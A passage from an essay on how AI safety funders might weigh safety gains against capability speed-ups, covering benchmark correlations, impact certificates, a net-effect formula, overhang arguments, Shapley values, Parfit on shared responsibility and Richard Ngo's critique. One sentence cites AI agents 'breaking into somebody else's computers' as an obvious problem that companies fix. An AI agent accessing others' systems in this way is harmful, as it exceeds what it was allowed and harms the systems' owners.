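Benchmark labels can also mislead funders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Rankings on the accuracy part of BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. The BBQ accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

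*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) nevertheless builds a funding rule on the test. It describes a hypothetical organisation that helps AI companies to cooperate, charges them for the resulting speed-up and spends the money on alignment research. Kapelko assumes that if ρ is the correlation with capabilities, a share ρ of each grant speeds up AI and the rest improves safety. The organisation should therefore fund only work with a low ρ, and if ρ is too high, arranging more deals doesn't help. But a correlation of 0.8 between two rankings doesn't mean that 80 per cent of a grant goes to capabilities, and the formula has no sensible meaning for the negative correlations in the table. Grantmakers would do better to use the correlation as a prompt for questions.

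### Payments that can't go below zero

Screening requires someone to review a project before it starts, but some funders prefer to pay for results afterward, through prizes or impact certificates. A researcher sells an impact certificate to an investor, who hopes that a philanthropist will buy it later if the project has done good. The philanthropist then doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed. However, a certificate's price can't fall below zero, so an investor loses no more on a project that does great harm than on a useless one.

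Suppose a philanthropist promises $1,000 for every unit of good, and investors can choose between two projects. The first will certainly do 40 units of good. The second has an even chance of doing 100 units of good, perhaps by making models more honest, or 200 units of harm, by helping companies release dangerous models early.

| | Safe project | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | 40 units | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 units |
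| Expected payment, never below zero | $40,000 | 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000 |
| Expected payment if harm counts | $40,000 | −$50,000 |

An investor would pay more for the gamble, even though it makes the world worse on average. Raising the possible harm from 200 units to 2,000 would not change the payment. Competition adds to the problem, because whoever is most optimistic about a dangerous project will bid the most for it and bear none of the damage.

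A deposit would help. If the investor put down $30,000 and lost it when the project did harm, the gamble's expected payment would fall to $50,000 − 0.5 × $30,000 = $35,000, and the safe project would be the better investment. But the gamble would still be profitable unless the deposit was at least $100,000, which many small research groups couldn't afford. Someone would also have to decide, perhaps years later, whether harm had occurred and who had caused it.

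The philanthropist could instead announce that they won't pay for any project that looked harmful when it began, even if it turned out well. Investors would then have a reason to examine the risks at the start. But this again requires judging projects in advance, which certificates were supposed to replace.

Ordinary grants create a milder version of the same incentive. Researchers can leave a harmful project off their list of achievements, and a funder can leave the grant out of its appeals to donors. If donors reward only the remaining successes, researchers and funders both do better by taking large risks. A funder that publishes its worst grants gives up that advantage and may lose donors to rivals that publish only their best.

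## How to net a speed-up against a safety gain

Alignment research can lower the risk of a catastrophe and bring powerful AI forward at the same time. A funder that wants to enter both effects in one record has to express them in the same unit. The simplest choice is the chance of a catastrophe:

net effect = S − c × T

S is how many percentage points the work takes off that chance. T is the speed-up in years, compared with what would have happened without the work. c is how many percentage points each lost year adds to that chance. The work does more good than harm if S − cT is above zero.

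As an invented example, suppose that a new training method lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent, so S is 0.1 percentage points, and that each lost year raises it by one point, so c is 1. The method breaks even if it brings AI capabilities forward by T = S / c = 0.1 years, or 36.5 days. A speed-up of three days, in line with Christiano's guess for his own work on RLHF and language models, would add 3/365 = 0.008 points of risk and leave a net benefit of about 0.09 points. Habryka's figures for ChatGPT imply a speed-up of at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Six weeks, the middle of that range, would add 0.115 points of risk and leave a net harm of about 0.015 points.

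The table keeps S at 0.1 and varies the other two inputs. Six months is the low end of one estimate for OpenAI's safety-motivated staff.

| Speed-up | Net effect if c = 0.1 | If c = 1 | If c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | +0.099 | +0.092 | +0.059 |
| 6 weeks | +0.088 | −0.015 | −0.475 |
| 6 months | +0.050 | −0.400 | −2.400 |

Two people could agree completely about what happened at OpenAI and still disagree about whether to accept this method, because they differ on how much risk a lost year adds. Someone who thinks it adds 0.1 points could accept even a six-month speed-up for the sake of the method, while someone who thinks it adds five points should reject the method if it brings powerful AI forward by more than about a week.

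A funder that is unsure of the speed-up should use the probability-weighted average of the possibilities, which can be far from the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method saved AI companies three days and a 10 per cent chance that it set off a race and saved them a year. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 365, or about 39 days. This is past the break-even point, even though the speed-up was most likely only three days.

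### Putting a price on a year

Forecasters have built models that estimate how long various policies would delay AI. Their results are in days and months, so a funder still has to judge how much risk a month of delay removes. Kapelko's proposal to charge AI companies for speed-ups would also need such an estimate.

People who agree that AI should slow down can disagree about how much extra time would reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Dario Amodei's view that with an extra year or two "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years.

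Someone who expects slower progress can still value each extra year more if they start from a much higher estimate of the risk. If one person thinks two extra years would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, and another thinks ten extra years would cut it from 50 per cent to almost nothing, a year is worth an average of 2.5 percentage points to the first and about 5 to the second.

### Work that others would have done anyway

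If a company would have invented the same method a year later, the funder can claim only the safety gained from having it a year early, and is responsible only for the speed-up from that year's head start. One commenter on Ngo's *What just happened?* complained of "a kind of accounting fraud" in which people treat their good effects as counterfactual but not their bad ones. Another replied that counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways", and that even a laboratory with no commercial aims would have to keep up with the most capable AI to have much effect on safety. That may be true, but any acceleration from keeping up still counts towards the laboratory's T.

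Halving both S and T halves the net effect without changing its sign. Replaceability therefore shrinks a grant's net effect, whether good or bad. It can make a harmful grant beneficial only if it reduces the harm more than the benefit.

Applying this to RLHF leads to the awkward argument that alignment researchers' work on it was either neutral or harmful. If companies would have developed the method just as soon without them, the researchers made no difference, and if companies would have taken longer, the researchers gave them a useful commercial method early.

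A commenter on Ngo's essay argued more generally that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless". Companies eventually notice and try to fix obvious problems, such as their agents breaking into somebody else's computers. Solving such a problem earlier may give the world no extra time to benefit from the solution, because more dangerous AI also arrives earlier. Researchers then have fewer years to work on the problems that companies will neglect.

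Another participant objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough for governments to halt AI development until someone solves it. If development continues, an early solution may prevent harm. The participant did accept the weaker conclusion that outsiders make less difference than they expect on problems everyone can see.

Christiano agreed that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, but he thought that by developing it early, researchers could start sooner on whatever came next. They could also steer the field towards a clean, flexible method, in which developers can change what they reward, before companies settled on something more makeshift.

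The value of an early start depends on how much of the time researchers could use. Suppose a full year of building on RLHF would lower the risk by 0.1 points, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves a year later. Most of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models. If only the last two months of the year were productive, S falls to 0.1 × 2/12 = 0.017 points. With c at one point a year, the break-even speed-up then falls to about six days. Christiano's figure of a few days would still give a small net benefit, but a speed-up of six weeks would cause a net harm of about 0.1 points.

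Steering the field towards a better method could have a longer-lasting effect, since the improvement would remain after companies had caught up. But the size of the improvement depends on what they would have used instead. Christiano suspected that RLHF and imitation of good examples differ little in safety. If he is right, and companies would otherwise have relied on imitation, steering them to RLHF did little for safety. Replaceable work isn't always neutral or harmful, but that description is fairly close to right for RLHF, because researchers could use so little of the time they gained.

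### The overhang argument

Some people think a speed-up can itself make AI safer. Using up an overhang of cheap hardware or untried methods early brings dangerous AI closer but may slow the last stage of development.

One defender of the argument said it concerns the pace of progress at a given level of capability, rather than on a given date. Researchers and politicians can do more once nearly dangerous systems exist, so months at that stage are especially valuable. For a similar reason, Christiano preferred a world where training a transformative model costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. In the cheaper world, spending could grow much faster once people saw what AI could do.

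A numerical example shows what the argument requires. Without a speed-up, suppose nearly dangerous AI arrives in January 2032 and becomes fully dangerous 12 months later. With the speed-up, it arrives in January 2031 but takes 18 months to become fully dangerous. The world loses 12 ordinary months of preparation and gains six critical ones. If an ordinary month lowers the risk by 0.05 points and a critical month by 0.2, the net effect is

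6 × 0.2 − 12 × 0.05 = +0.6 points,

even though fully dangerous AI arrives six months sooner. If the critical stage grows by only one month, the net effect is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 points. With these values, the critical stage has to grow by at least three months to make up for the 12 that the world loses.

The argument is coherent, but Ngo objects that people can use it to excuse speeding up anything. Whatever they want to work on, they can assume that something else will stay scarce and slow AI down later. One person improves algorithms, assuming that hardware will be the limit, while another encourages investment, assuming that algorithms will be. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". If enough people reason this way, together they remove every limit they were relying on.

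Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would help use up an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power.

Hardware was the most plausible lasting limit, because companies need years to build chip factories. Yet the success of language models attracted huge investment in hardware. Ngo cites a comparison in which five technology companies spend more on capital investment than the world spends on oil and gas production. One commenter replied that companies would have rushed to expand the supply whenever the race began, and would have done so faster if it had begun later. If that is right, much of the investment would have come anyway. But the example above holds only if the early speed-up leaves less room for later growth, and demonstrations that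 attract investors can increase that room.

Ngo also thinks the overhang arguments conflict with what many people in the field now expect, that AI will soon improve its own software so quickly that it needs little extra hardware. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who disagreed with much of the essay, thought this was a good point and called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Their defender answered that even explosive software progress would be slower with fewer chips. A third participant thought the explosion would probably come just as companies were adding hardware fastest, and that people who had sped up AI to avoid an overhang had therefore chosen nearly the worst time.

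The argument still influences policy proposals. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new version of a model for a fixed period before using it internally. It would let them keep training during the tests, partly because, it argues, a delay in training "results in an algorithmic overhang". This use of the argument is more careful than most because it identifies what would build up (better algorithms) and when the company would use it (in the delayed training run). A funder can ask anyone who defends a speed-up this way to be just as specific about which input will stay scarce and whether the speed-up will encourage people to produce more of it.

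### From one company's delay to the field's

T measures how much sooner powerful AI arrives anywhere, so a few weeks gained or lost at one company rarely change T by as much. Lifland reports that in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he considers slightly too low. Because research continues in the meantime, the company can start training with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

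A similar conversion applies to speed-ups. Suppose a grant lets a company start one training run six weeks early but doesn't otherwise change its research. If the ratio is the same, powerful AI arrives about 2.5 days sooner rather than 42 days. With c at one point a year, the harm is 0.007 points instead of 0.115. A critic who used the company's six weeks would overstate the harm almost seventeenfold and, if the grant's safety benefit were 0.1 points, would wrongly conclude that it had done net harm.

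This correction doesn't apply to Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT, which already refer to the arrival of powerful AI anywhere.

A change that affects every new model also matters more than a single delay. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help develop the next. Gould and Bostock tested a 60-day wait in the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about twice the wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects waits of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He generously assumes that companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every small improvement.

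Limiting how companies use their computing power could slow AI progress more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, that share is 64 per cent.

| Change | Estimated delay | Reduction in risk if c = 1 |
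|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | about 0.007 points |
| Every new model waits 14 days before helping with research | 37 days | 0.10 points |
| Every new model waits 60 days | 126 days | 0.35 points |
| Capabilities research gets at most 15% of computing power | about a year | about 1 point |

The estimates in the table refer to slightly different milestones, from dangerous capabilities to superintelligence, so only the large differences between them mean much.

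Larsen and Dean count computing as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. This rule is sensible for a cap, because companies could otherwise relabel their research as safety work, but it would be a poor way to judge a funding record. A funder that followed it would count the speed-up from RLHF and ignore everything RLHF did for safety.

The conversion also depends on rivals. If one company slows down, others can keep going and reduce the effect, but they also learn from the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. By the same reasoning, a speed-up at the leading company spreads to its followers, while a speed-up at a company far behind may not make powerful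 AI arrive any sooner.

All these conversions depend on the model behind them. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model, mainly by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research results will be useful in the real world. In the adapted model, AI that can do almost all white-collar work arrives in February 2029, or in June 2027 with the faster rate of improvement. Because this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, an estimate of two or three days is too model-dependent for a funder to treat as a measurement.

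### When a lost week costs most

The harm from speeding up AI by a week changes over time. Christiano thought that bringing a moment like ChatGPT's launch forward by a week was no great loss, partly because so few people were doing anything about AI risk in 2018.

However, a discovery in 2018 may take away a week of preparation much later. Suppose it brings every subsequent model forward by one week. Alignment researchers lose a week with the weak models of 2018, but they have as long as before to study each later model. A legislature that needs five years to pass a law, or a university that needs five years to train a researcher, loses a week just before powerful AI arrives. An early speed-up therefore does little harm to research that depends on advanced models but more to work that takes years regardless, unless the earlier models also prompt people to start that work sooner.

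Many people expect the last months to be the most valuable. Carl Shulman, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a pause would do much more good later, and that a voluntary pause too early could waste the chance. Ngo is sceptical of such arguments, which depend on people recognising the right moment and still being willing to stop.

If Shulman is right about timing, a funder can't reuse an old calculation for a new grant. Suppose c was 0.2 points a year in 2018 and is 5 points a year in 2027. The harm from a one-week speed-up would be 0.004 points in 2018 and almost 0.1 points in 2027. Someone could reasonably defend the early work on RLHF and still object to a similar spillover from research on scalable oversight today.

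### Competitors, uneven safety and public attention

The sum leaves out the effects on competition and regulation that worried Habryka. A funder can add a term for changes in who builds AI and under what rules, but will have to estimate it mostly by judgement. Even a small value matters, because in the opening example a three-day speed-up left a net benefit of 0.09 points, which slightly more reckless competitors could cancel.

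Safety research can also backfire without making AI more capable. According to *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" means the probability of catastrophe), cautious companies adopt new safety methods voluntarily and slow down, while reckless companies ignore the methods and pull ahead. The reckless companies then attract more investment and use their stronger models to improve the next ones, which widens the gap.

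Suppose that a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to build powerful AI first. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the cautious company wins and 20 per cent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 15 per cent. A new safety method then cuts the cautious company's risk to 8 per cent, but the extra testing lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent. The overall risk becomes

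0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.2 per cent.

The method works, but the world is slightly less safe. If the testing had lowered the cautious company's chance of winning only to 45 per cent, the overall risk would have fallen to 14.6 per cent.

The essay recommends spending more on lobbying, so that governments make every company adopt such methods. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, since reckless companies may adopt some of the methods, customers may prefer safer products, and cheaper tests may slow cautious companies very little. It also acknowledges that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so the gap it warns of had not yet appeared.

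This danger is greatest for methods that take a company time and don't improve its products. RLHF did improve products, so companies had good reason to adopt it. A funder that avoids commercially useful research to prevent spillover may therefore support methods that only careful companies will use. Methods that take little time avoid much of this problem, as do rules that apply to everyone.

A speed-up can leave more time to prepare for powerful AI if it also draws public attention earlier. By Christiano's figures, ChatGPT's release drew attention to AI about 15 weeks early and brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. If governments had started preparing as soon as they noticed, they would have gained 11 to 14 weeks. If the speed-up was instead 8 to 16 weeks, as Habryka estimates, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one.

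Those weeks help only if people use them. One of Ngo's readers thought that without ChatGPT, AI might have developed quietly for longer and then become dangerous much more suddenly, but was unsure whether the attention ChatGPT drew made up for the earlier arrival. More recently, Lifland and colleagues report, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI. People inside the industry are evidently responding to more capable AI, although signing a letter doesn't slow its development.

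### Whether faster AI is a cost at all

So far c has been positive, but some people think a speed-up has benefits that should reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow capabilities progress so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. His position makes sense if a year of delay saves more lives by lowering the risk than it loses by postponing cures.

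A rough calculation puts both in the same unit. About 60 million people die each year. If getting powerful AI a year sooner would save a quarter of them, that is 15 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill everyone in a world of 8 billion people, each percentage point of added risk would kill an average of 80 million. Getting AI a year sooner is then worth about 15/80 = 0.19 points of risk. A funder that had set c at 1 would lower it to 0.81, but one that had set it at 0.1 would conclude that faster AI is good even without a safety gain. Counting future generations would give the risk more weight, because extinction would prevent them from living.

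Others doubt that people would do much with extra time. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter imagined that everyone worried about AI had avoided speeding it up for the past 15 years. Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have worked on AI, though more slowly. Researchers would have had few chances to study how advanced systems think and learn, and no head of an AI company would have warned the public about extinction. If so, losing a year to faster progress in that period did very little harm. The commenter may underestimate what people could have done without advanced models, such as training researchers and drafting laws.

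Another participant pointed out that if AI systems will eventually do most alignment research, making them more capable also speeds up later safety work. But even allowing for AI's help, Lifland doesn't think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. This disagreement greatly affects c. If AI will do most of the work at the end, people need time with capable, trustworthy systems, and the years before those systems exist are worth less.

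The same participant suggested that some people in the effective altruism movement accept faster AI because they care more about improving the future if humanity survives than about raising the chance that it survives. A sum that counts only the chance of catastrophe can't represent this view. Someone who holds it would need to estimate whether a speed-up puts better people in charge of AI or leads to better institutions, and these estimates would be at least as uncertain as c.

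People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and people who think it is almost certain whenever powerful AI arrives can agree that a one-year speed-up adds little risk. But if the second group is right that everyone will die, the speed-up takes a year of life from 8 billion people. If those people would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, the loss is as large as that from adding 2.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

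## Who bears responsibility for a speed-up

Even a funder that knew how much harm a speed-up had done would have to decide how much of it to count against its own record. ChatGPT depended on donors' money, researchers' methods and a company's decision to launch it. How much harm each of them caused is also a separate question from how much blame each deserves, since people can cause harm without being at fault, or act recklessly and happen to cause none.

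### Dividing up the weeks

Suppose a funder, a research team and a company together bring powerful AI forward by 12 weeks, and the speed-up required all three. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened without a particular party. By this test, each is responsible for the full 12 weeks. That makes 36 weeks in total, although AI arrived only 12 weeks early.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains from cooperation, always add up to the right total. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins:

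φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of parties, P is the group that joined before party i, and v is the speed-up that a group would cause by itself. The sum covers all n! orders in which the parties can join. Three parties can join in six orders, and the 12-week speed-up happens only once all three have joined. Each party joins last in two of the six orders, so its share is 12 × 2/6 = 4 weeks.

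The but-for test has the opposite problem when a project has more contributors than it needs. If either of two donors could have paid for the project alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither seems responsible. In the Shapley calculation, whichever donor joins first adds all 12 weeks, and each is first half the time, so each is assigned six weeks.

| What the 12-week speed-up required | But-for test | Shapley values |
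|---|---|---|
| A funder, a research team and a company | 12 weeks each, 36 in total | 4 weeks each |
| Either of two donors | 0 weeks each | 6 weeks each |
| A company and any one of three donors | 12 weeks for the company, 0 for each donor | 9 weeks for the company, 1 for each donor |

In the last case, the company adds all 12 weeks unless it joins before every donor, which happens in a quarter of the orders.

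Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people should judge charitable work by Shapley value. If either Newton or Leibniz had never lived, the other would still have invented calculus, so neither gets any credit under the but-for test. In Sempere's example of a shared harm, ten people each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but each one's Shapley value is a tenth of the harm.

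Sempere also thinks the but-for test leads donors to choose badly. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. A donor who expects the other to join will count all 15 units as his own and prefer the joint project. If both do this, they achieve 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each would count 7.5 units for the joint project and choose a separate project.

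Critics reply that the figures don't need to add up. In an example from *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a debater wins by two votes to one, and the debater and the two judges who voted for the win are each fully responsible for it. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already rejected the idea that each participant produces only a share of the total, in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. In one example, four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part, and one of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. If he credits himself with only a quarter of the joint rescue, or 25 lives, he will save the 50 instead, and the 100 will die.

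Sempere accounts for what people could otherwise have done, which helps in cases like this. But the calculation then requires estimating what every possible combination of parties would have achieved. Three parties form seven combinations, and each estimate is as uncertain as the single one in the but-for test.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. Sempere illustrates this with an Indian state that vaccinates children and a charity that sends parents reminders. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. In the 12-week example, a critic who counted the company's board, engineers and cloud supplier separately would cut the funder's share from 4 weeks to 2.4, even though the funder's actions would be the same.

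A more serious problem for funders is that Shapley values can give a harmful grant a positive score. Suppose the funder and the research team together produce a safety benefit worth 10 weeks of extra time, while the 12-week speed-up needs both of them and the company. Without the grant, the world would have lost the 10-week benefit but avoided the 12-week speed-up, so the grant did 2 weeks of net harm. But the funder's Shapley share is half of the benefit and a third of the harm, or 5 − 4 = +1 week. Real cases often look like this, because a safety finding can be useful as soon as researchers publish it, while a speed-up usually needs a company to build and sell something.

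The but-for test is better for choosing grants because it measures what the choice changes. Shapley values are more useful for comparing the records of several funders without counting the same result repeatedly.

Dustin Moskovitz relied on the but-for test when he defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI by saying the laboratory would have found money elsewhere. Even if three donors were willing and one was enough, each would still have a small Shapley share of the responsibility. For RLHF, the but-for test makes the researchers responsible only for the head start they gave companies. Shapley values would also make them partly responsible for what happened after others would have caught up, just as Newton shares the credit for calculus with Leibniz.

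### When someone else would have done it

Parfit worked for years on cases in which each person can say that his own act made no difference. In the best-known case, he imagines that two men shoot him at the same moment and that either bullet alone would have killed him. In 1984 he thought that each man acted wrongly because together they caused the death.

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) took this back. He distinguished what people ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given their evidence. Given all the facts, the two men acted wrongly together, but neither did so individually. Blame, however, depends on what each ought to have done given his evidence. If neither knew about the other, each had good reason to believe that he was killing someone, and is as guilty as a successful murderer.

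It is harder to say what is wrong if each man knows the other will shoot. If they agreed on it beforehand, Parfit thought, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. If they had no agreement but there was some chance the other would hold back, each should have held back if he would lose nothing by it. If each was certain the other would shoot, Parfit considered their motives.

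Other philosophers have questioned both of Parfit's positions. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) defends a version of the 1984 principle and discusses an objection by Eggleston, who thought the principle implied that merely taking part in a harmful group can matter morally, which fits badly with Parfit's attack on dividing up the total. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the appeal to group effects and suggests that the intentions of the people involved determine whether each acts wrongly.

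AI companies make the two gunmen's excuse when they say a rival would soon have launched the same product. On Parfit's later view, this is a fairly good excuse for a company that is certain about its rivals and would lose a lot by waiting. But companies rarely have good reason to be that certain, and their own launches make their rivals hurry. The same applies to a funder who says others would have paid. Open Philanthropy's grant made OpenAI look respectable, which may be partly why OpenAI attracted some of the donors and recruits who could supposedly have replaced Open Philanthropy's support.

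### What people could have known, and luck

Parfit used another example to show that a good decision can be certain to miss the best result. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and water is rising. A rescuer can close one of three gates. The first saves all ten if they are in one shaft and nobody if they are in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine either way. The expected numbers saved are 5, 5 and 9, so the rescuer should close the third gate, although someone who knew where the miners were could save all ten.

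Parfit's standard is what someone had reason to believe, which may differ from what they did believe. Open Philanthropy therefore can't excuse the OpenAI grant just by saying it never thought about a race. Ben Hoffman published the argument about a race in April 2017, before the payments of 2018 and 2019. But no one, including Hoffman, could have known how large the effect would be, and a small risk of a speed-up could have been worth taking for real influence over OpenAI.

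For RLHF, responsibility depends on when researchers worked on it. In 2017 most researchers thought training on human judgements was impractical, so few could have expected it to help sell a chatbot. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI was training models on customers' requests, and anyone working on the project could see its commercial value.

Many people judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Moral luck*, Nagel (1976) discussed drivers who neglect to have their brakes checked. Two drivers may be equally careless, but we blame one much more if a child runs in front of his car and he can't stop in time. Nagel was replying to Bernard Williams, who imagined the painter Gauguin leaving his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he would become a great artist. Williams thought our verdict on Gauguin would depend partly on whether he succeeded. Kant, by contrast, thought a good will keeps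 its full worth even if it achieves nothing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Luck*).

Parfit agreed with Kant that if anyone deserves blame, the amount can't depend on luck. He accepted that we feel otherwise. A parent who has left a baby in the bath, for example, runs upstairs thinking that he doesn't yet know how badly he has behaved. Parfit thought we should try to correct such feelings.

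He seems right about blame, so anyone reviewing a funder should also look at how it decided on grants that turned out well. Critics concentrate on OpenAI and RLHF because both became famous, but a funder that made fifty other grants without asking about spillover was just as careless each time, even if no spillover followed. The harm belongs in the record whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

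### Side effects and later choices

Many moral traditions judge harm more leniently when a person foresees it as a side effect than when they aim at it or use it as a means, though the harm must still be in proportion to the good. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI, and any speed-up was a side effect. Any speed-up from the first experiments with RLHF was also a side effect, since their purpose didn't require companies to sell anything.

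Some of the people who argued from overhangs can't call the speed-up an unfortunate by-product. They wanted AI to advance sooner so that it would advance more slowly later, which makes the speed-up their means of achieving safety. Their choice may still have been right.

Later choices by other people also seem to reduce responsibility. Courts often treat someone else's free and informed decision as breaking the link between an earlier act and the harm, but they are less willing to when that decision was exactly what the first person should have guarded against. OpenAI's leaders chose to take Microsoft's money and to release ChatGPT, and no donor or researcher forced them to. If those choices were wrong, the leaders bear the largest share of the blame.

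Others still bear some responsibility, because when something works, companies usually sell it. A researcher who gives a company a better way to train chatbots should expect it to launch a chatbot. Open Philanthropy would find it even harder to deny responsibility, because it paid for a seat on the board to influence such choices. And if someone else's later free choice removed all responsibility for harm, it would also remove all credit for benefits, so Coefficient Giving could claim none when the UK's AI Security Institute took up Redwood Research's work.

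### Ngo's argument about trust

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, thinks donors can draw conclusions from these events without settling how much harm the events did. In *What just happened?*, he writes that he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about effects on that scale. He is confident that great power shouldn't go to people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, or to communities that fail to hold such people accountable.

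He explains the pattern partly by how alignment researchers justified their work. They asked what difference a project would make, given what everyone else was doing. The future might go, or the past might have gone, in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which their favoured project helps. Money, prestige and the wish to matter then influence which one they find.

The justifications also became less and less direct. Some research tried to solve the hard parts of alignment. Christiano's work on RLHF was supposed to enable more of that research, and Amodei's larger models were supposed to help work like Christiano's. Each step sounded reasonable, but in the end people could defend building the world's most powerful AI as support for alignment.

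Ngo also blames the wider community for being afraid to criticise powerful people and too ready to assume good faith. This made it hard to agree openly on who was deceiving themselves or others. He includes himself in this criticism. He once downvoted one of the few early posts that questioned AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He also joined OpenAI largely for money and prestige.

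Ngo compares arguments about marginal effects to a fund manager who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. The manager's plan depends on other people making similar plans, and his own buying makes the bubble bigger. He thinks researchers who sped up AI because someone else would made the same mistake, since the "someone else" was often another safety researcher.

His alternative is to choose as if on behalf of many more people than oneself. He argues that other people copy what they see, that each choice helps set a norm for the field, and that people who think alike will tend to decide alike. He also argues that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because the mistake matters most when the influence is large. He adds the Kantian thought that one should act on principles everyone could follow. Someone who chose this way would be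 less likely to join a reckless company to limit the damage, or to race because "we're the good guys". Jaan Tallinn conceded something similar when he said the objection to investing in AI was fair under functional decision theory.

Ngo asks individuals to state which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say publicly when those beliefs turn out to be false or they change their minds. He prefers personal statements because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei himself had said publicly that Anthropic did not intend to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them. He wants people to demand an honest discussion of what went wrong, not a tribunal, and to use the answers when they decide whom to fund, work for or associate with.

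### Replies to Ngo

Several readers thought that Ngo's argument had to account for the size of the harm. The people he criticises mostly agreed that speeding up AI was bad in itself but thought other benefits could outweigh it, so showing that they sped it up doesn't show that they failed by their own standards. One participant added that achieving the opposite of one's aims should mean leaving things worse than if one had done nothing, and he thought the safety community had left alignment better at any given level of capabilities. Another answered that the community may still have done worse than it would have by choosing an obvious alternative, such as staying out of capabilities work.

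Ngo's argument has a gap, because if he can't tell whether the overall effect was bad, he can't say that people achieved the opposite of their overall aim. His charge is stronger when measured against the narrower promise to advance alignment more than capabilities, which Anthropic's founders, for example, may well have broken. It also works against anyone who keeps the same conclusion while changing their reasons for it.

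Sam Marks of Anthropic came closest to accepting Ngo's terms. He said he would have made many of Christiano's choices and should change his own course if those choices had made things worse, but he wanted a careful account of their benefits before concluding that they had. Ngo replied that such an account would require the kind of counterfactual he thinks nobody can assess reliably. Marks had still done what Ngo asks of people by naming a belief his career depends on.

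They also discussed an analogy with the years before the First World War. Ngo imagined a peace movement whose leaders go to work on more accurate weapons to spare civilians. The leaders attract huge investment in weapons and end up unable to tell sincere members from people making excuses. Marks thought such engineers could still do good while knowing that they helped their army. He was defending his research rather than the race itself. He also said that someone who wants to improve the world is very unlikely to do best by accelerating their preferred AI company.

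Ngo's rule about choosing for many people can lead to the opposite conclusion. One reader imagined everyone who worried about AI staying away from the companies, and concluded that this would be more dangerous because only people without such worries would be building AI. Another reader pointed out that this was Ngo's own test. The rule doesn't specify which group to imagine or how the rest of the world would respond, so it leaves plenty of room for the rationalisation it is meant to prevent.

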